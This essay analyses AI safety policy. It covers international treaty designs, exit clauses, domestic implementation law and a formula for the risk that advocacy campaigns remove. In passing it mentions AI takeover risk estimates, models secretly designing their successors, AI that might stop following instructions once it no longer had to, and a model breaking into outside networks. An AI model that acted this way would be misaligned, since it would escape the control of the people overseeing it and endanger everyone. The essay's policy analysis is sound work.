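Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose a conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Developers above a computing threshold could continue working under strict supervision. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of their models, security and management, and could pause development if the risk became unacceptable.

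A government that doubts the danger could sign this treaty more easily, since it would give up little unless the auditors found a serious problem. If they did find one, there would be no reliable measure of the risk, and the developer's government could dispute the result just as its company was about to gain a large advantage. The dangerous model might also already exist, so governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier for this reason.

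The conditional treaty still seems the more realistic starting point. It could become much safer if members agreed in advance which test results, including inconclusive ones, would automatically trigger a pause.

PauseAI's proposal to halt the chip supply chain would need fewer governments to agree, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control most of the essential companies. But stopping production would leave more than 20 million frontier AI chips in use, so companies could keep training models for years as the chips wore out. *Building the Pause Button* adds licences, inspections and limits on training to deal with this. It includes none of the measures for detecting hidden data centres that Koopmanschap and Barten looked for, although Koopmanschap co-wrote it.

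A supply-chain halt without China could also backfire. Chinese companies already make some AI chips, though fewer and less advanced ones. Chinese leaders would probably see the halt as a stricter form of American export controls and spend even more on their own factories. The proposal makes more sense as a way to enforce an agreement with China than as a substitute for one.

The scenario *AI 2040* "Plan A" also depends on an agreement between the United States and China. Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety research group Redwood Research, used the name "Plan A" in an October 2025 essay for a future in which a strong international agreement mostly ends the AI race. Development could then slow for perhaps ten years while governments and companies invested heavily in safety.

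A controlled slowdown of this kind would preserve more of AI's benefits than MIRI's halt, and researchers could study each new model before anyone built the next. But it would be harder to inspect. Under a halt, inspectors would mainly have to check that nobody was training a large model. If AI kept improving, they would also have to check what very capable models were doing, including whether those models were secretly designing their successors.

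### Ending the agreement

Before governments sign a treaty, they will want to know how they could leave it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined comparable treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that specified when its purpose would be complete. The treaties mostly dealt with how a dissatisfied member could leave.

Finke compares several conditions for relaxing limits on AI. A fixed date is easy to verify but has no connection to whether AI has become safe. A period without accidents is weak evidence, since models built under the limits may be much less dangerous than those built after the limits are relaxed. Progress in safety research is a better guide to the risk, but experts disagree on how much would be enough.

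He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long, and members might need to respond to a non-member building one.

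MIRI's draft has no end date. A member could leave only after 12 months' notice, and would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment first. The limits would end when conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that before the limits are lifted, alignment researchers should have a record of success lasting several years, and experts should agree that the researchers' methods work.

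Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted to resume the race could refuse every proposed condition and wait for the treaty to expire. Under MIRI's, China or the United States could keep the limits in place forever by refusing to relax them. If the danger is as great as both expect, a deadlock that preserves the limits is safer than one that ends them. But governments may refuse to sign a treaty they cannot foresee leaving, so a five-year agreement might be all they would accept.

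No exit clause can stop a determined great power from leaving a treaty. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited its warships, and the treaty ended two years later. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A state that meant to race for superintelligence would be unlikely to hand over its chips when it left, even if it had promised to. The four-month notice period mainly gives the other members a little time to react.

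### National laws to carry out the treaty

Article IX of the draft requires each member to make companies and researchers comply by giving a domestic agency responsibility for the research limits and passing any laws needed to punish violations. Members would also need legal authority to register private chips, move them and admit foreign inspectors.

The United States was slow to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies. It ratified the convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the necessary law until October 1998, and the Commerce Department issued its regulations at the end of 1999. If the United States took as long with an AI treaty, the 120-day deadline for registering chips would pass more than two years before American companies had rules to follow.

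The same act weakened the convention by letting the president refuse an inspection of any American facility on national security grounds, although the convention gives members no right of refusal. If Congress put a similar exception into an AI statute, China would probably claim one as well.

American courts could cause further delay. Moving privately owned chips might count as taking property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. Limits on publishing research might violate the right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy was constitutional.

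Congress could settle some of these questions before any treaty exists. It could set up a register of chips, decide how to compensate their owners, and create a procedure for inspections. If it waited until the treaty was signed, it would have four months to do all of this, and states that wanted to cheat could use that time to hide their chips.

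## How much risk the chain might remove, and which law to ask for

A treaty would be hard to get and hard to enforce, and any American law that might lead to one would first have to pass Congress. Multiplying the chances of these steps gives a rough estimate of how much risk a campaign could remove. The estimate is far too uncertain to settle anything by itself, but it shows which beliefs matter most when advocates choose between a modest law and a ban.

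### A worked estimate

Let *p* be the chance that a campaign gets a law passed that would otherwise have failed, *e* the chance that the government enforces it, and *r* the existential risk that an enforced law removes. Let *t* be the change in the chance of a strong treaty that the law causes, and *R* the risk that such a treaty removes. The campaign then removes a risk of about

*p* × (*e* × *r* + *t* × *R*).

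The first product in the brackets is the law's effect at home, and the second is its effect through a treaty. Both depend on *p*, because a bill has neither effect unless it passes.

Suppose the campaign has a 2 per cent chance of deciding whether the law passes. Suppose the law then has an even chance of being enforced, and would cut the risk by 2 percentage points if it were. Suppose it also raises the chance of a treaty by 5 percentage points, and the treaty would cut the risk by 38 points. The 38-point figure comes from one forecaster's estimates, and the other numbers are invented.

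0.02 × (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.38) = 0.02 × (0.010 + 0.019) = 0.00058

So the campaign removes 0.058 percentage points of risk, about two-thirds of it through the treaty. The law is ten times as likely to be enforceable at home as to produce a treaty, but the treaty removes 19 times as much risk as an enforceable domestic law.

A law could also make a treaty less likely, perhaps because legislators would feel they had dealt with the problem. In this example, the total turns negative if the law lowers the chance of a treaty by more than about 2.6 percentage points, since 0.010 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 0.026. In that case, a larger *p* would not help, because it would make a harmful law more likely to pass.

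| Case | *p* | *e* | *r* | *t* | *R* | Risk removed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.002 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.0005 |
| Main example | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.058 |
| Hopeful | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| The law hinders a treaty | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.38 | −0.018 |

The hopeful total is almost 800 times the cautious one, and no available evidence rules out either.

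Advocates can still find even the small numbers persuasive. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, removing 0.058 percentage points of risk saves 4.6 million lives in expectation. A campaign that cost $10 million would save them for about $2 each, while the best charities found by the evaluator GiveWell need several thousand dollars to save a life. In the cautious case, the campaign would cost $250 per life saved, which is still much less than those charities need.

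That ought to make people suspicious, because with billions of lives at stake, almost any guess other than zero makes a campaign look wonderful or monstrous, depending on whether the guess is positive or negative. In the table's last row, the same campaign causes 1.4 million deaths in expectation. Whether the law helps or hinders a treaty therefore matters more than the exact size of any input.

The formula also leaves out that a campaign may make a treaty more likely without passing any law, by convincing officials that the danger is real. If this raised the chance of a treaty by only 0.1 percentage points, it would remove 0.038 percentage points of risk, two-thirds as much as the whole chain in the main example. This is a good argument for asking for a treaty directly, as groups such as MIRI and PauseAI do.

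The formula also errs in the other direction by giving an unenforced law full credit for its effect on a treaty. A law that nobody enforces would do little to impress Chinese negotiators. If a law helped only when enforced, the total would fall from 0.058 to 0.039 points.

### Where the 38 points come from

Ryan Greenblatt's October 2025 essay sorted possible futures by how much political will there is to prevent AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. His Plan D is close to the present situation, with perhaps ten people inside a leading company trying to put safety measures in place. He put the risk of takeover at about 45 per cent under Plan D and about 7 per cent under Plan A, which has a strong international agreement. The difference is the 0.38 in the formula.

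Greenblatt has since become less optimistic about Plan A. By the summer of 2026, he put its risk at about 19 per cent and still put Plan D's at about 45. The new figure is for the scenario in *AI 2040*, which he contributed to and which the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Getting the risk down to 7 per cent would require a nearly ideal version of the plan. With the revised gap of 0.26, the campaign in the main example removes 0.046 points instead of 0.058, and the law can lower the chance of a treaty by up to 3.8 points before it does net harm.

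Neither gap is a measured effect, because measuring one would require comparing the number of takeovers across many worlds with a treaty and many without. Greenblatt has a good record of forecasting AI capabilities, but nobody can check his takeover forecasts against outcomes within months, as he can with those. He changed his figure for Plan A by 12 points in less than a year, which is reasonable for a judgement but shows how uncertain the figure is.

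The treaty also isn't the only reason for the 38-point gap between the two plans. In a world that reaches Plan A, leaders are frightened enough to make large sacrifices, and they would probably also fund safety research and punish careless companies, so some of the gap is due to their fear rather than the treaty. A treaty that reluctant governments signed under pressure would remove less risk. The gap also measures only the risk of takeover, which leaves out other existential risks such as misuse or a government that uses AI to stay in power forever.

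Greenblatt put the risk at about 20 per cent under Plan C, in which the leading company uses most of its lead over its rivals to work on safety, with little help from the government. On his original numbers, 25 of the 38 points therefore require no treaty. A national law that reliably turned Plan D into Plan C would have an *r* of 0.25, more than twelve times the value in the main example. Annual audits would not do that, but a law that made every American developer pause when its own tests came back badly might partly do so.

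Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts the danger slightly lower than Greenblatt's revised figure. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he said that even Plan A would carry roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. He compared this to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but still thinks every alternative is worse. He and his co-authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. If the true chance is 10 per cent, the *t* of 0.05 in the main example means that one American law raises the chance of a treaty by half, which is a lot to expect.

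*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects responses to the plan from informed people who disagree widely about *R*. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and push ahead. He thinks a complete shutdown would remove much more risk than Plan A, which would remove little. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario implausible. Anyone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent must put *R* at 0.01 or less, however good the treaty is.

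Ramez Naam, a technology writer, objects that Plan A's controls on computing and research are a recipe for authoritarianism, despite its authors' intentions. Mowshowitz rightly finds it absurd to compare limits on AI chips with the worst governments in history. But Naam has identified a real omission, because *R* should be the risk a treaty removes minus any risk it creates. For example, someone might try to capture the inspectorate, because it would need enough power to stop secret AI research.

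### What a message to a legislator might be worth

Advocates can study *p* more easily than the other inputs, because legislators vote often and researchers have run experiments on them. Dickens analyzed the cost-effectiveness of messaging campaigns, in which constituents write to their representatives about a bill, and concluded that they look valuable. He suspects that these campaigns, rather than protests, may be the most important thing PauseAI US does. In May 2025 the group asked its supporters to write against a proposed ten-year moratorium on AI regulation.

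An estimate of this kind has to cover how messages affect votes, how votes affect a law's chance of passing, and how much the law would lower risk. The figures here are illustrative and are not Dickens's. Suppose a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate and its sponsors expect 57, with a standard deviation of four, which gives it about a 27 per cent chance of passing. A campaign then writes to all 100 senators and makes each of them one percentage point more likely to vote yes, a twelfth of the effect that phone calls had on Michigan legislators. The sponsors now expect 58 votes, and the chance of passing rises to about 35 per cent.

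That large gain of almost 9 points depends on a close vote. If the sponsors had expected 45 votes, the same campaign would have raised the bill's chance of passing from about 0.01 to 0.04 per cent. Most bills never get a vote. If this one has a 5 per cent chance of reaching a close floor vote, *p* is only about 0.0044, less than a quarter of the value in the main example.

If a campaign cost $1 million, the average cost per law would then be about $230 million. With the other inputs from the main example, each percentage point of existential risk removed would cost roughly $78 million. A philanthropist who believed those numbers should consider that a very good price, since the industry's main political fund raised $125 million for a single election.

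The weakest assumption is the 5 per cent chance of a close vote. The experiments on legislators tested whether messages change votes. None tested whether messages persuade a committee chair or party leader to schedule a vote, which is the stage where AI bills have failed so far. The effect of letters is also hard to estimate from results. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium that PauseAI US opposed, so no letter can have decided the final vote. The letters may have helped produce that margin, or the senators may have had other reasons.

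### The case for asking for a moratorium

Dickens wants a global ban on developing superintelligence until somebody proves it safe. He would want regulations that prevent a superintelligence from killing everyone if anyone knew how to write them, but he argues that nobody does, so the best remaining option is not to build it yet. He also thinks, less firmly, that a pause is the best way to handle dangers that would remain even if AI did what its developers wanted, such as misuse, or people gradually losing influence over a world that AI runs.

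He does not expect this plan to succeed, calls it "a bad plan", and says he has no strong argument for his view that it is less bad than the others. He puts the chance of doom at around 50 per cent and thinks that if people survive, it will be mostly by luck.

Dickens's pessimism about modest laws corresponds to an *r* close to zero in the formula. Such laws can still have value, because with *r* at zero and everything else as in the main example, the campaign removes 0.038 points of risk, all of it through the treaty. This is roughly why he supports modest laws, along with the chance that he is wrong and they work. Since this value comes through the treaty, he should also care a good deal about which modest law passes. A register of computing power would help to enforce a later halt, while a requirement to publish a safety framework would help very little.

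The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok criticizes the idea of buying time. Anthropic developed a powerful model called Claude Mythos in 2026, and he asks what anyone could have worked out about making it safe if development had stopped in 2023. He thinks safety has improved along with capability, and that companies will keep working on it because customers want products they can control. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, replies that Plan A lets AI advance quickly to the level of top human experts and pauses only then.

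Larsen's answer works for Plan A but not for a moratorium that starts now. Dickens could reply that researchers still understand today's models poorly and would have plenty to study during a halt. He could add that customers will pay for an AI that follows instructions, but cannot tell whether it would keep following them once it no longer had to. I find no similar reply to the narrower point that a halt in 2023 would have come too early for researchers to learn much about models like Mythos.

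### Small steps or a ban

Advocates who ask for modest laws mostly see them as first steps. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so a law that slowed American companies would slow Chinese ones too. The measures he lists as useful include tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, and limiting the share of computing power a company may spend on research, for example to 20 per cent, with the rest reserved for serving customers. Greenblatt makes a similar argument about the treaty, saying that worse versions of Plan A "can bootstrap into better ones".

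Suppose a national ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by 10 points if the government enforced it, and would raise the chance of a treaty by 20 points. With the other inputs unchanged, the bracketed part of the formula comes to 0.126, compared with 0.029 for the modest law. A campaign for the ban is then the better choice if its *p* is above about 0.46 per cent, which is less than a quarter of the 2 per cent in the main example.

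The chance of a ban before January 2029 is probably below one in 200, because it would need either Donald Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses of Congress. A later president might sign one, especially after a serious incident, so the main reason to work on a ban now is to have it ready.

The two campaigns need not compete for the same people or money, and each may change the other's prospects. The ban campaign's effect on the modest law's chance matters more than its own chance of success. If the ban campaign has a *p* of 0.1 per cent, it removes about 0.013 points of risk directly. If it also doubled the modest law's chance from 2 to 4 per cent, it would remove another 0.058 points. If it instead lowered that chance by half a percentage point, it would increase risk overall.

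### Do bold demands help moderates?

PauseAI US expects a bold demand to make moderate laws easier to pass. A legislator who has just heard a request to stop frontier AI development may find compulsory testing reasonable by comparison. Sociologists call the influence of a movement's radicals on its moderates the radical flank effect, and it can help or hurt the moderates.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether radical groups increase support for moderate ones in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022). In two online experiments, 2,772 people read about moderate and radical groups in the animal rights and climate movements. The radical groups increased support for the moderate ones only when they used extreme tactics, such as destroying property. An extreme agenda pursued by ordinary means had no such effect. This is discouraging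 for PauseAI US, which combines a bold demand with peaceful, lawful methods. Adopting extreme tactics would be a poor response, since Dickens read the research on disruptive protest and found it ambiguous.

A study of the climate movement is more encouraging. In *Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse* (2019), Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman analysed about 42,000 news articles from the years when McKibben's group was urging universities and pension funds to sell their fossil fuel shares. The demand was bold, but the group pursued it by lawful means. Ideas that had been marginal, such as a carbon tax, gained attention as the campaign spread. However, Congress has never passed a carbon tax.

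Psychology experiments suggest that people are more likely to agree to a small request after refusing a large one if the same person makes both. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked students to spend two hours a week for two years counselling young offenders, and everyone refused. When the same person then asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for an afternoon, about half agreed, compared with 17 per cent of students who heard only the smaller request. In a second experiment, the effect disappeared when a different person made the smaller request, so the students seem to have agreed in return for the first person's concession.

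Senators with advisers are very different from students on a pavement, but the distinction between a concession and a separate, smaller request is still useful. PauseAI US has a full-time lobbyist and has run a letter-writing campaign for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill to test models before sale. A lobbyist who asks for a pause and then settles for that bill is making a concession, whereas a separate group that proposes audits the next day is not, and the legislator may just be tired of the subject by then.

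California's experience fits the theory, since Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. But the companies objected less to SB 53, so he might have signed it without the earlier bill. The federal bills also became stronger after Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed their ban, but the summer's incidents and the election could explain that just as well.

### Does a first law lead to a stronger one?

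American drug regulation is the best precedent for advocates who want to proceed in steps. A 1906 law banned adulterated medicines and false labels but let companies sell new drugs without testing them. A bill to strengthen the law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. Then, in 1937, a company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The Food and Drug Administration could seize the product only because the label called it an elixir, which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. After the deaths, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

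The weak law helped because it had created inspectors who could track down the bottles, and because their struggle to find a legal basis for seizing the bottles showed what the law lacked. Still, the stronger law took 32 years and a disaster. If AI developers are only a few years from superintelligence, advocates cannot wait that long, and the disaster that leads to a stronger law might be the one they are trying to prevent.

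Cigarettes are the best precedent for the opposite fear, that a weak law will block stronger ones. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission issued a rule requiring strong health warnings on packets and in advertisements. The next year Congress replaced it with a milder warning on packets alone. The same statute stopped states from requiring anything more on the packet, and stopped regulators from requiring warnings in advertisements for several years. The Food and Drug Administration did not get power over tobacco until 2009. A weak federal AI law that preempts state laws could have a similar effect, and could easily lose more than 2.6 points of *t*.

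Even a law that blocks nothing can reduce the demand for a better one. In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein ran six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. When they offered participants a cheap measure that enrolled households in green energy by default, support for a carbon tax fell. The cheap measure seems to have given people false hope that they could solve the problem without paying much. When the researchers explained how little it would achieve, it no longer reduced support for the tax, and people still supported the cheap measure.

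That last result suggests that advocates should tell legislators plainly that an audit law will not make superintelligence safe. If the experiments' findings on green energy also hold for AI, saying this will lose the bill little support. Promising safety may win a few more votes but prevent the next law from passing.

The early evidence on AI itself is mixed, since Illinois went further than California but New York weakened its own law. In 2025, Dickens wondered whether Scott Wiener, who had sponsored laws far too weak to prevent extinction, would sponsor stronger ones if he reached Congress. Wiener takes his seat in Congress in January 2027.

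A law can also provide for its own next step. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is unsure whether superintelligence is close. He suggests that sceptics and worriers agree in advance on events that would make both sides much more open to a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 per cent or an exceptionally severe pandemic. Both sides could accept this because sceptics expect none of these events to happen and worriers expect some of them to.

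Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone should expect them to honour it, since people have already rushed past many supposed red lines in AI. Putting the triggers in a statute would help, because the stricter rules would then take effect unless Congress acted to cancel them, and the bias towards the status quo that makes safety laws so hard to pass would make these rules hard to cancel. Buterin's examples would come too late. Better triggers would be events that an official can confirm while people are still in control, such as a model breaking into an outside network, or a company handing most of its AI research to AI.
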